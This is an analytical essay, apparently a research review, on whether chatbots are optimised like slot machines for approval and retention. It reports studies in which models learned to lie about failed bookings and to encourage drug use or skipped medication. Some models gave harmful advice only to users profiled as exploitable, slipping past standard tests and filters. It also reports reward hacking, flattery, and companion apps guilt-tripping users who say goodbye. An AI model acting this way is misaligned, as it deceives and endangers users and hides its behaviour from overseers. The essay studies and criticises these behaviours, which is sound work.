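| Therapy-style conversations | Encourage harmful urges, such as drug use or theft | 4.30 | 8.61 |
| Booking tickets or tables with a tool that fails | Hide the failure | 2.91 | 8.28 |
| Advice on whether to try something harmful | Play down the risks | 8.35 | 9.50 |
| Political questions | Agree strongly, however extreme the view | 6.76 | 9.62 |

Before training, the model almost never behaved badly, except in some of the advice conversations. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and kept getting worse. The trained model told a chef recovering from heroin addiction that it was fine to take "a small hit" before a food critic's visit. It told a couple that it had reserved their anniversary dinner even though the booking system had returned an error. It also encouraged a transplant patient to skip a dose of the drug that prevents organ rejection.

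The size of the increase in ratings is a poor guide to the harm. In the advice setting, ratings rose by little more than a point, but users became much more likely to go through with the harmful action.

Some of these habits carried over to settings the models had not been trained on. The model trained on advice conversations scored 7.68 in the booking setting, compared with 2.91 for the original model, because it consistently lied about bookings. The model trained on therapy conversations scored 9.56 on political questions, almost as high as the model trained on those questions.

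### Targeting the few who reward bad advice

In the first round of experiments, every simulated user rewarded bad behavior. That assumption is reasonable for failed bookings, since nobody can see the error message, but not for therapy, since many people would resent a therapist who encouraged them to steal. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of "gameable" users, who rewarded the model for endorsing harmful urges, and users who preferred sound advice. Before each conversation, the model saw a short profile of the user, including character traits.

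Even when only 2% of users were exploitable in this way, the model learned to give them harmful advice while behaving well with nearly everyone else. In one example, the model received the same message from two versions of Mateo, a restaurant owner who had been yelling at his staff and his wife. When his profile described him as open to feedback, the model suggested exploring the causes of his anger. When it said he believed the chatbot was infallible, the model told him that his staff and family were "weak and incompetent" and that he should yell more often.

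The ratings help explain why the model learned to distinguish between users. A model trained only on exploitable users gained 4.31 points from them. But the other users, who had given the original model 6.79, gave this one 1.42, a loss of 5.37. If a model treated everyone alike, harmful advice would raise its average rating only if:

*exploitable share × 4.31 > (1 − exploitable share) × 5.37*

This requires about 55% of users to be exploitable. There is no such threshold for a model that can tell users apart, because it can harm one group without losing the other's approval. In the experiment where 2% of users were exploitable, their average rating rose from 4.30 to 6.50, and everyone else's rose from 6.79 to 7.14.

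The model learned to exploit some users even though, by the figures above, they accounted for only about 11% of the total improvement in ratings. Problem gamblers, by contrast, supply much of a casino's revenue. The slot machines described earlier can't target exploitable players during play, since they offer everyone the same game.

A profile that calls someone gullible makes targeting easy, so it matters whether a model could identify exploitable users from subtler clues. The preprint *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) reported that the exact difference between profiles did not seem to matter much. Reviewers suggested further tests, and the published version includes four, each with half the users exploitable.

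In one test, the only clue in a user's profile was a favorite color, red for exploitable users and blue for the rest. The model learned to target people even faster than it had with the gullibility traits. It also succeeded without any profile when the two groups wrote clearly different opening messages. It struggled when those messages were hard to tell apart, but did better once it had seen a second message from the user. Less obvious clues made the targeting less accurate. In the two hardest tests, 75% of conversations with exploitable users were harmful, as were 20% of those with other users, who had never rewarded harm. The researchers did not repeat these tests with 2% of users exploitable, where mistakes about the other 98% would reduce the model's reward much more.

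### Safeguards that fell short

Williams and colleagues first tried to prevent the harm by mixing in standard safety data from public collections of human judgments about helpful and harmless answers. This had little effect on behavior in the therapy setting, even when safety data made up 75% of the training examples.

It did improve the model's results on standard tests. One of these measures how far a user's stated opinion sways the model's answers to factual questions, with lower scores meaning less sycophancy:

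| Model | Sycophancy score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 |
| Therapy, all users exploitable | 0.21 |
| Therapy, 2% exploitable | 0.13 |
| Therapy, with safety data added | 0.06 |

The model that gave harmful advice to 2% of users was indistinguishable from the original on this test, and the one with added safety data looked like the best of the four. A general quiz contains none of the clues that trigger the bad behavior, so finding it would require tests that resemble the conversations the model was trained on. OpenAI's problem in April 2025 was simpler, since it wasn't testing for sycophancy before release.

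As a second safeguard, GPT-4o-mini removed conversations it flagged as harmful before training. This reduced harmful behavior in several settings but did not reliably prevent it. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. One user wanted a weekend pass to a film festival but worried that reading subtitles would be tiring. The model trained with the filter agreed that it could be, and suggested trying a shorter film or a trailer first.

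In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful after training only on borderline examples that the filter had let through. If slightly worse advice keeps earning slightly higher ratings, training can make the model's advice much worse than anything in its examples.

Reading the model's reasoning would not have been a reliable check either. When the researchers let trained models reason privately before answering, the reasoning occasionally contained apparent plans to manipulate the user. More often, it presented the harmful advice as good for the user.

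### How far do the results carry over?

Williams and colleagues trained on feedback from simulated users rather than real people, whose ratings would have been expensive and ethically difficult to collect. They also made the settings unusually favorable to bad behavior. The booking tool always failed, and users who took the harmful action always enjoyed it. The exploitable users consistently rewarded validation, whereas a real person in the same state might be grateful for it one day and furious the next.

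Commercial developers' other reward signals might also limit the worst behavior. The models tested were small, too. The researchers got similar results with three versions of Google's Gemma 2, but the largest had 27 billion parameters and all three date from 2024. It is hard to say whether more capable models would behave better or worse. They may have firmer safety training, but they are probably also better at working out who they are talking to.

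The results are more relevant to manipulation than to prolonged use. Conversations lasted only one or two turns, and the reward was the user's rating, not the length of the session. When the researchers tried conversations of up to ten turns, training became unstable and harmful behavior did not increase much. The experiment does not show whether a model trained on approval would try to keep people talking.

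There is some evidence from real people. Wen and colleagues, whose study Williams and colleagues cite in their defense, found that preference-based fine-tuning can teach models to mislead human evaluators about whether an answer or code is correct. The stakes in that study were lower, and the evaluators had no profiles that a model could exploit.

### Training on real users' reactions

More recent work uses feedback from people who were using a chatbot for their own purposes. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a model trained to produce answers that users were likely to mark with a "Love" reaction. In live use, "Love" reactions rose by as much as 28%, and the model's tone became more positive. The study is closer to a clean test than the GPT-4o update because the researchers could compare versions trained more or less aggressively on a single user signal.

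The most aggressive version also began saying "Bye!" more often. Such farewells appeared in 2.8% of its turns, four times the original rate. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chat models already in public use, suggests why goodbyes might score well. It reports that people tend to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries such as "thank you" and "have a good night" are common. A model trained on those clicks can learn to favor pleasantries even though they weren't the reason people were satisfied. This result doesn't fit the comparison with slot machines well, because a chatbot that says goodbye too readily is unlikely to prolong the session.

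The same developers also found evidence pointing the other way. They built one model to predict whether a user would click thumbs-up and another to predict whether the user would continue the conversation. Both models' rankings of chatbot versions closely matched those of the ordinary reward model, so approval and engagement seem to overlap a good deal in that product. However, the study was small and compared predictions rather than measured session lengths. People also used the product for romantic role play, among other things, and someone enjoying a story has an obvious reason to continue it.

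The developers concluded that neither signal was suitable as a direct reward, partly because an experiment with them had failed. They had noticed the flattery at the end of conversations, and also that users rarely click thumbs-up on a clarifying question, so a model trained on thumbs would learn to give a long answer instead of asking what the user meant. User signals still influence training, but less directly. The chat model writes several answers, and the developers choose which to train on using a ranking based partly on predicted thumbs and continuation.

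A developer who replaces users with an AI judge to avoid flattery may lose information about real mistakes. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had models revise their answers with and without seeing users' feedback. Models that saw the feedback fixed the problem significantly more often, but AI judges frequently failed to recognize the corrected answer and preferred a worse one. OpenAI similarly noted that a thumbs-down rating usually means something went wrong.

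### Choosing the version people like best

Even without thumbs ratings in training, a company optimizes for approval if it builds several versions of a model and releases the one users like best, much as a casino keeps the games that earn the most. OpenAI trained HH partly on thumbs ratings and then chose it partly because users liked it.

The effect of selection depends on how closely flattery goes with approval among the candidates, and on how many candidates there are. If both traits follow a bell curve, the winner's flattery will exceed the average candidate's by:

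*expected increase = r × m*

Here *r* is the correlation between flattery and approval, and *m* is how far the best candidate's approval typically exceeds the candidates' average. Both the increase and *m* are in standard deviations. With five candidates, *m* is about 1.16, so a modest correlation of 0.3 gives an increase of 0.35 standard deviations. The increase from one launch would be hard to notice. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If each had started from the previous winner, with the same spread among candidates, the total increase would have been about 1.7 standard deviations.

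Selection is less precise than training because it compares a handful of models instead of a great many individual answers, but in one respect it is more likely to favor prolonged use. A reward model that scores single answers does not measure what the user does the next day. An A/B test can run for days and record how often people return, so it can favor a habit-forming version even if nobody knows which of its features forms the habit. This makes the employees' account of HH's daily return rate more relevant to the comparison with slot machines than the thumbs ratings are.

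Public rankings create similar pressure. Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by its visitors' votes, placed a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick second in April 2025. Lambert describes it as a variant tuned for the site's voters, with long, emoji-filled and relentlessly enthusiastic answers. Meta released a different version to the public, which later ranked far down the leaderboard.

OpenAI ignored its testers' doubts and launched the version with the better numbers, as one would expect of a company maximizing approval and retention. But it withdrew that version within days. A company that cared only about those numbers might have kept it, unless it expected the ridicule to drive users away.

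## Do companies train or select assistants for retention?

Some companies have described in detail how they got people to talk to a chatbot for longer or return to it more often. The most open accounts come from makers of companion apps, which are chatbots sold mainly for friendship, romance or role play. For general assistants such as ChatGPT, the public evidence is mostly companies' statements about themselves and news reports about internal messages.

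### Two chatbots built to hold attention

Microsoft launched XiaoIce, a companion chatbot, in China in 2014. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports that its developers optimized it for the number of conversation turns per session, which reached an average of 23. When a conversation stalled, XiaoIce introduced a new topic.

The developers knew that a chatbot could inflate this number with vague replies such as "I don't understand, what do you mean?" These may prompt another message, but few people return to a chatbot that keeps using them, so the developers averaged the measure over one to six months. They also added skills such as booking tickets, which often shortened conversations, because they expected people to form a stronger bond with a more useful companion.

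The longest text conversation Zhou and colleagues found lasted 29 hours and 33 minutes and had 7,151 turns, about one every 15 seconds. They present such conversations as evidence that XiaoIce forms long-term relationships. But they also set a 30-minute timeout on each session to force users to take short breaks for their health.

Chai, a companion app, trained reward models on its users' behavior. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) started with GPT-J, a small language model that they had fine-tuned on fiction. They labeled past replies automatically, using two separate measures. On the first, a reply was good if the user went on to send more messages. On the second, it was bad if the user pressed a button to get a different reply. They trained a reward model to predict these labels. The chatbot then wrote four replies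 to each message, and the user saw the one with the highest score.

The researchers tested three reward models for 30 days, each on a separate group of new users. The table compares each group with users whose chatbot had no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
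| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so a 30.3% increase could mean a rise from 10% of users to 13%, or from 2% to 2.6%. This is still direct evidence that a company selected a chatbot's replies to increase retention and succeeded.

The first two rows also show that a method's effect on engagement can differ from its effect on retention. In this product, choosing replies that kept the conversation going made conversations much longer, but choosing replies that people didn't reject brought back twice as many additional users.

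Another experiment by Irvine and colleagues comes close to directly testing whether selecting for approval prolongs use. They trained reward models on the ratings of one to four stars that users gave to individual replies. Reward models that predicted at least two or at least three stars lengthened conversations by about 9% and 10%, respectively. One that predicted four stars had no clear effect (1.2%, with a margin of error of 2.5 points), perhaps because users gave four stars to 84% of the replies they rated. In a separate test, the best reward model based on continued conversation lengthened conversations by about 51%, so selecting for engagement prolonged use far more than selecting for approval. The chatbot was much weaker than current ones, and its users had come for entertainment, so these figures are not good estimates for a modern assistant.

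### Approval as a route to retention

Retention is hard to train on directly because whether someone returns next week depends on much besides the chatbot, and any single reply has little influence on it. A developer who wants more people to return may therefore look for a more immediate signal that correlates with returning, and user approval is an obvious candidate.

Meta's researchers trained a model to earn "Love" reactions partly because those reactions predicted retention. Before training, they checked which kinds of feedback predicted that a new user of the Meta AI chatbot would still be active 8 to 14 days later. According to *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, an increase of 10 percentage points in a user's first-day rate of Love reactions was associated with 8% higher odds of retention. The same increase was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds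 for thumbs-down.

These are correlations, and people who already like a chatbot are likely both to praise it and to return. Love reactions are also rare, at about 0.1% of messages, so an increase of 28%, the largest in Meta's live test, adds only about 0.03 percentage points. Even if the whole correlation were causal, that increase would raise the odds of retention by about 0.02%. Meta's study shows that developers considered retention when they chose an approval signal, but gives little reason to think that training on that signal brought many people back.

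Stronger evidence comes from Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, a chatbot for mental health support. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict 39 user behaviors that might follow a given reply, such as expressing appreciation, gaining an insight or returning within a certain number of days. They then tested different combinations of these predictions as rewards, using simulated users and a separate model that estimated whether each user would come back.

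Rewarding only the predictions about users returning raised estimated retention by 0.78 percentage points. Rewarding only users' agreement with the chatbot, a signal similar to approval, raised it by 1.47 points, almost as much as a balanced combination of 26 signals (1.54 points). The researchers interpret this result as sycophancy. The simulated users also wrote shorter messages and showed fewer signs of distress, which the researchers attribute to people disclosing less rather than feeling better.

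Zhu and colleagues warn that their simulation can rank versions but can't reliably measure how much they differ. They also considered the agreement-only version too risky to try on real users, so its effect on real-world retention is unknown. Instead, they fine-tuned the model using the 26-signal combination and compared it with the existing chatbot in a three-week live test with about 6,700 users in each group. The fine-tuned model raised the share of users who came back by 2.15 percentage points after one day and 2.60 points after seven.

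This is preference-based fine-tuning with retention as one of its stated goals. In defense, the company argues that people can benefit from Ash only if they return, and that heavier users tend to show more improvement in depression. But people who are getting better may also find it easier to keep up a routine. The live test did not measure symptoms, though users expressed more insight and positive emotion, as well as more agreement.

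### What happens when users say goodbye

A companion app can also try to stop people from leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six popular apps, 200 times each, with GPT-4o playing the user. After four exchanges, GPT-4o said it was leaving, and the researchers checked the app's reply for guilt-tripping, hooks and other attempts to delay the exit.

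They found such attempts in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.AI and 13.5% from Chai, an average of 37.4%. The sixth app, a wellness chatbot called Flourish, made none. Companies can therefore avoid the behavior, but the audit doesn't show why the other chatbots did it. On several of these apps, users create the characters, so a character may cling to the user because its creator wrote it to be possessive. The rate is also a poor measure of how hard a company optimizes for retention, since Chai had the lowest rate of the five although it had published a method for maximizing engagement two years earlier.

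To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people chat with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion replied with an ordinary farewell or one of five manipulative messages, and participants could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read a short exchange containing one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

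| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains that the user hasn't answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
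| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five messages kept people longer, but not because they enjoyed the conversation more. The researchers found that curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" hook, while anger led people to send extra messages after the more aggressive replies. Among a sample of participants who kept writing, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were being polite, including one who told the chatbot, "You take care of yourself too."

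The extra time is modest. In three sets of real conversations the researchers examined, only 12 to 23% contained a goodbye. If the hook added 82 seconds to a fifth of conversations, the average conversation would grow by about 16 seconds. The effect might be larger among heavy users, since people said goodbye in more than half of the longest conversations. It might also wear off after people had encountered the hook a few times, which can't be tested in a single session.

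The resentment column is more worrying because the hook, the most effective message, didn't make people more inclined to quit, while the guilt-tripping and the imaginary arm-grabbing made them much more inclined to. A company that tested these messages and kept whichever improved both session length and retention would probably drop the clingy ones and keep the hook. Users would have less to complain about but would still stay longer than they intended.

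Heavy use doesn't guarantee a viable business. Character.AI, once valued at over $1 billion, announced bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). It had faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. In early December, the company reported in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that a buyer had won its platform with a bid of over $32 million. The sale still needed court approval, and the company said the service would keep running.

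### What makers of general assistants say they want

OpenAI stated its position most clearly on August 4, 2025, in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*. It wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that the product worked. The same day, it introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions.

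But OpenAI also wrote that it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. This is a retention metric. The two statements are compatible, since a company can care a great deal about the number of visits without caring about their length. Both statements allow for a product that people consult briefly about everything.

Internal messages from the following months put more emphasis on growth. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the company faced severe competitive pressure. They also report that a memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. According to Fortune (2025), chief executive Sam Altman declared a "code red" that December and delayed other projects, including advertising, to focus on improving ChatGPT. By February 2026 he was telling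 employees that ChatGPT was again growing by more than 10% a month (The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is growing again, plans new model this week*).

A target for daily users differs from one for time on device, and a company can meet it by attracting new customers or fixing bugs. But it also rewards changes that turn weekly users into daily ones, whatever their reason for coming back. The target may help explain why OpenAI had released HH, the GPT-4o version that users returned to more often, despite its testers' doubts.

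Anthropic's position is similar to OpenAI's public one. In Claude's constitution, published in January 2026, the company writes that it wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted person who cares about us is, so that people return because they benefit and not because they feel compelled. That standard is better than a return rate but much harder to measure. Readers can't tell from a statement of intent which numbers a company looks at when it chooses between two versions of a model. Meta's researchers were more specific in 2025. They recommended using predicted Love reactions, alongside checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety, to decide which models to release.

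None of this shows that a major developer currently trains a general assistant directly on session length or return.

### How the money comes in

A casino earns from every spin, but chat companies have several ways of earning money, and these create different incentives.

Under a flat subscription, extra messages only add to the company's costs. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and each message costs one cent to answer. Someone who sends 300 messages leaves the company $17, and someone who sends 600 leaves it $14. On those figures alone, the company should want subscribers to send fewer messages.

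Heavier use could still be more profitable if it made subscribers more likely to renew. In this invented example, if 90% of subscribers renew each month, the average subscription lasts ten months and the 300-message user is worth $170 in total. If sending 600 messages a month made people more attached to the product and raised the renewal rate to 92%, the average subscription would last 12.5 months and be worth $175, even though every additional message loses money.

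Sherwood News notes that tech companies make more ad money the more time people spend on their platforms. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. Before that, free users only cost the company money unless they later subscribed or their conversations helped improve the model. With ads, a longer conversation can cover its own cost if it includes enough of them. The ads don't prove that OpenAI has changed how it trains its models, but they give the company a stronger financial incentive to depart from its August 2025 statement about time spent.

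Usage pricing, in which customers pay for the amount of text a model processes, also rewards volume. Businesses that build on a company's models commonly pay this way, but they can see the bill and compare suppliers, so a company whose model pads its answers may lose customers. *Position*, a paper on optimizing language models for well-being, argues that usage pricing and retention goals both favor interactions that feel smooth and satisfying in the moment (*Position* (2026)).

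The farewell audit of companion apps suggests that revenue models alone don't determine how apps behave. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai carried ads, while Replika and Character.AI relied on paid extras. Of these five, two of the apps with ads had the highest rates of manipulative replies, and the third had the lowest. The audit's six apps are too few to settle the question.

Changing the revenue model would not remove sycophancy. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) distinguishes two causes: raters reward affirmation however the developer earns its money, and a developer that depends on attention and retention has a further reason not to correct the sycophancy. The first cause would still apply to a nonprofit that trained on thumbs-up ratings.

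### Is coming back a sign of benefit?

OpenAI's argument for watching return rates is that people come back to useful tools. This is often true. A carpenter's repeated use of a tape measure, for example, isn't a sign of addiction. The Chai results partly fit this argument, since users came back more when the chatbot gave them fewer replies they wanted to replace.

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) examine when this reasoning fails. They imagine a platform that wants to make its users happy but can only observe what they do. Their example is a party host who sees an empty bowl of potato chips. The guests may want more chips, or they may wish someone would take the bowl away.

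In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a thoughtful self, and only the thoughtful self's preferences count as what the user really wants. The user consumes items one at a time, which could be videos or, in a chatbot, replies. Four numbers describe the situation:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the thoughtful self, as long as it is still interested.
- *W* is the value of spending that time on something else.
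- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the thoughtful self still wants more.
- *p* is the chance that an item draws the impulsive self on to the next one. The researchers call this "moreishness".

A visit has two phases. The user first gains *v − W* per item until the thoughtful self has had enough, and then loses *W* per item until the impulsive self lets go. On average:

*session length = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)*

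*net benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)*

The thoughtful self also decides whether to visit, and stays away if the expected benefit is negative. Suppose *v* is 2, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.9. The table shows what happens as the content becomes more moreish and nothing else changes.

| Moreishness (*p*) | Items per visit | Net benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
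| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 (the user stays away) |

A platform that measured only session length would see sessions get steadily longer until the user suddenly quit. It also couldn't tell good sessions from bad ones. Visits of 19 items could have a benefit of 1 if the content has a moreishness of 0.9, or a benefit of 19 if the content has no moreishness but stays interesting for longer.

In the model, retention is a better sign of benefit to the user than session length is. The thoughtful self decides whether to visit, so a return means that the user expects to gain something. This supports OpenAI's choice to watch return rates instead of minutes. However, the gain could be tiny, since the user in the table returns just as reliably for a benefit of 1 as for 10.

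Return visits also indicate an assistant's value only to the extent that users can judge it. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that people can estimate what a visit is worth to them. That is reasonable for someone who knows they wasted an evening on videos, but less so for sycophancy. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often mistook flattery for objectivity, and people who don't know that advice was bad have no reason to stay away.

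A low *W* can also bring people back. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) followed 18 people in the United States who used general chatbots for emotional support. Many worried about dependence, one-sided validation or privacy, but kept using them because they couldn't afford therapy or didn't want to burden their friends. One had given up on therapy at $200 and couldn't afford a discounted rate either. Their return shows that a chatbot was better than their alternatives, which may be a real benefit, but it doesn't show that the chatbot was good for them or that a less validating one wouldn't have helped more.

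A company may not have to choose between benefiting its users and keeping them engaged. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) models a recommendation system that can't measure how much users benefit, and finds that with a long enough horizon, the system can nearly maximize both benefit and engagement by showing some unusual items that a few people will love alongside popular ones. This is harder for a chatbot because it usually gives one answer at a time, so it can't easily show a candid reply next to a flattering one and track which the user is glad of a month later.

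Gambling shows the biggest gap in the case for retention, which is that addicted people also come back. Kleinberg and colleagues' model leaves out a central feature of addiction, that past use changes how much using again or stopping helps or hurts a person. Casinos also record how often customers visit, and Mollie, a video poker player Schüll interviewed, would have scored well on that measure because she kept returning even after losing entire paychecks.

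## Which slot-machine features have a counterpart in chat products?

Satisfied users and hooked users can both return often, so researchers have also looked for chatbot features that might hook people. Several resemble parts of a slot machine. A chatbot feature and a slot machine feature can be alike in form, if they look similar to the user; in cause, if companies built or selected both because they prolong use; or in effect, if both change what people believe or do in the same way. Likeness in form is easy to spot, but only likeness in effect would make the chatbot feature harmful in the way the slot machine feature is.

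### Where the comparisons come from

Shen and Yoon drew the most direct comparison in *The Dark Addiction Patterns of Current AI Chatbot Interfaces*, a paper for the human-computer interaction conference CHI 2025. They describe four features that might make chatbots addictive: answers that vary unpredictably, text that appears word by word, notifications, and empathetic, agreeable replies. According to a summary in *Sycophancy and Addiction* (2026), Shen and Yoon liken the uncertainty to "playing a slot machine" and the moving text to the machine's graphics. They argue that these features trigger dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward. They inferred this from neuroscience research and did not measure dopamine in chatbot users.

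In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Yoon and three colleagues later looked for these features in 334 Reddit posts and comments by people who described their chatbot use as addictive. They identified agreeable replies as a contributing feature in 13 entries and instant answers in two. They do not highlight unpredictable answers or notifications. This is only weak evidence that those features don't contribute, since people can only blame features they notice, and few gamblers would blame a reward schedule.

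Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) cover a much broader range of designs in *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US digital-rights organization. They classify 37 dark patterns, or designs that manipulate or deceive people against their own interests. They collected patterns from research on websites, games and other technologies and kept those that could apply to chatbots. Their examples come from news reports, earlier research and their own test conversations, which they warn may not be reproducible. This method is good for finding possible problems, but it can't show how common a pattern is or whether it works. For at least two of the 37, they know of no case involving a chatbot.

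*AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that a benchmark called DarkBench found dark patterns in roughly half of conversations across 14 models. The prompts were written for the test and an AI judged the answers, so the figure doesn't apply to ordinary use.

For *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 34 regular chatbot users aged 18 to 29. Participants read 11 scenarios, each with a manipulative reply and a neutral one, without knowing which was which. They said whether either reply felt manipulative and which they preferred. The study measured recognition and preference, but not how long anyone would have kept chatting.

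The table compares the main features. "Origin" means the most likely source of the chat feature.

| Slot machine | Chat product | Likeness | Tested in chat products? | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable payouts | Answers of varying quality and a "regenerate" button | Form | Only indirectly, and the result points the other way | Model error and random variation |
| Losses disguised as wins | Praise for poor work, false reports of success | Form, and effect on beliefs | Yes for beliefs, no for time spent | Approval training, partly model error |
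| Near misses | Almost-right answers that invite another prompt | Form | No | Mostly model error |
| Continuous play | Closing offers of further help | Form, possibly cause | Only similar messages in a companion chatbot | Unclear |
| Player tracking | Memory of the user | Form, in part | Yes for agreement, no for time spent | Interface choice |
| Loyalty rewards | Streaks and notifications | Form, probably cause | Apparently not | Interface choice |

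### Varying answers and the regenerate button

A chat model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a good answer one time and a poor one the next. Many products have a button that generates another answer. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of being good enough, regardless of earlier attempts, the button follows the same random-ratio schedule as a slot machine. The average number of attempts a user needs is:

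*attempts needed = 1 / p*

The user needs five attempts on average if one answer in five is good enough, and about 1.1 if nine in ten are.

Chatbots differ from slot machines in what happens after a reward. A slot machine win gives the player credits for more play, but someone who wanted a cover letter and got a good one can stop. Success therefore tends to end a session when people use a chatbot for a task. Role play is more like a slot machine, because a good reply makes people want to see the next one.

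Joshi and colleagues include variable rewards in their taxonomy and suggest that a company could strengthen the effect by making answers more random. They don't name a company that has done this, and their only source for the effect in chatbots is Shen and Yoon's paper. The claim that varying answers keep people chatting is therefore supported only by analogy.

Irvine and colleagues' experiment at Chai, the companion app described earlier, comes closest to a test. When the app chose replies that users were less likely to want to regenerate, the share of users active on day 30 rose by about a quarter. If the gamble of regenerating were a large part of the appeal, reducing the need for it should have driven people away. However, the replies presumably also became better on average, which could have hidden a smaller gambling effect. A cleaner experiment would give two groups answers of the same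 average quality, vary the quality more for one group, and compare how often each group came back.

People also regenerate answers for reasons that have little to do with gambling. *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns* (Hiniker, Chen and colleagues) quotes a user whose AI companion would suddenly say things like "Don't abandon me". The user sometimes regenerated the reply to get rid of the line, then felt bad about erasing it.

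### Praise for poor work and false reports of success

A loss disguised as a win combines a bad result with a signal that it was good. Amanda Guinzburg's conversation with ChatGPT about her essays had both. Stone and Stojnić recount that she became suspicious of its vague praise and asked whether it was really reading them. It replied that it was reading "every word" and quoted lines that did not appear in her work. She recognized the deception because she had written the essays, but someone who asks for a summary of an unfamiliar report would find such a deception harder to detect.

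*Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding* (2026), an essay published by fast.ai, applies the gambling term to vibe coding, in which people describe the software they want and let an AI write it, often without checking the code closely. The essay argues that large amounts of new code, and signs that the AI is working hard, can feel like a slot machine's celebratory noises. Programmers may not discover for weeks or months that the code is bad.

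The opening of *Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding* (2026), excerpted by Digital Humanities Now, quotes the software developer Armin Ronacher. He recalls spending two months "excessively prompting" Claude and losing sleep over it. He felt great about many of the tools he built, but later realized that he didn't use them or that they didn't work as he had thought. This is an example of misjudged progress, but it comes from one enthusiast and can't show whether misleading signs of success kept him going.

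There is better evidence that people fail to recognize flattery. In one of Shi and colleagues' scenarios, a user wants an honest estimate of their IQ and the chatbot responds with exaggerated praise. Only 17 of the 34 participants found this manipulative. In another scenario, 31 objected when a chatbot recommended particular products to someone asking about bedroom lighting. One participant, who rated her knowledge of AI at 1 out of 5, said she would have believed the chatbot's praise that she was in the top 1 or 2%.

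In another scenario, a chatbot praises someone for stopping their medication. One participant found the reply "heart-warming" but felt deceived after comparing it with a more responsible one. The comparison helped her see the problem, much as negative sounds helped slot machine players recognize losses disguised as wins. Chat users normally see only one answer, so they rarely get this kind of warning.

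People sometimes prefer flattery even when they recognize it. Of the 25 participants who considered the IQ estimate manipulative, 8 still preferred it. That group apparently includes people who changed their minds after the interviewer explained the pattern. Most gamblers in Dixon and colleagues' experiment likewise preferred the machine with winning sounds. But it's unclear whether praise makes people chat for longer or whether disguised losses prolong gambling.

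A chatbot's undeserved praise may be worse than a slot machine's celebration of a losing spin in one respect, because it is harder to check. The slot machine displays the player's remaining credits, so the player can see that the spin lost money. A chatbot that praises a bad business plan gives the user no similar way to check, and the user may not find out until the business fails.

### Almost-right answers

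If a model writes a spreadsheet formula that works everywhere except in the last column, the user will probably ask for a correction, much as a gambler might spin again after a near miss. Unlike the gambler, who has learned nothing about the next spin, the user knows what is wrong and can tell the model.

This makes the chat version similar to the experiment by Côté and colleagues described earlier, in which a near miss meant a 75% chance of winning next time. Continuing was sensible there, and it often is with a chatbot. To call the extra prompt a symptom of addictive design, researchers would have to show that people keep prompting after it stops being worthwhile.

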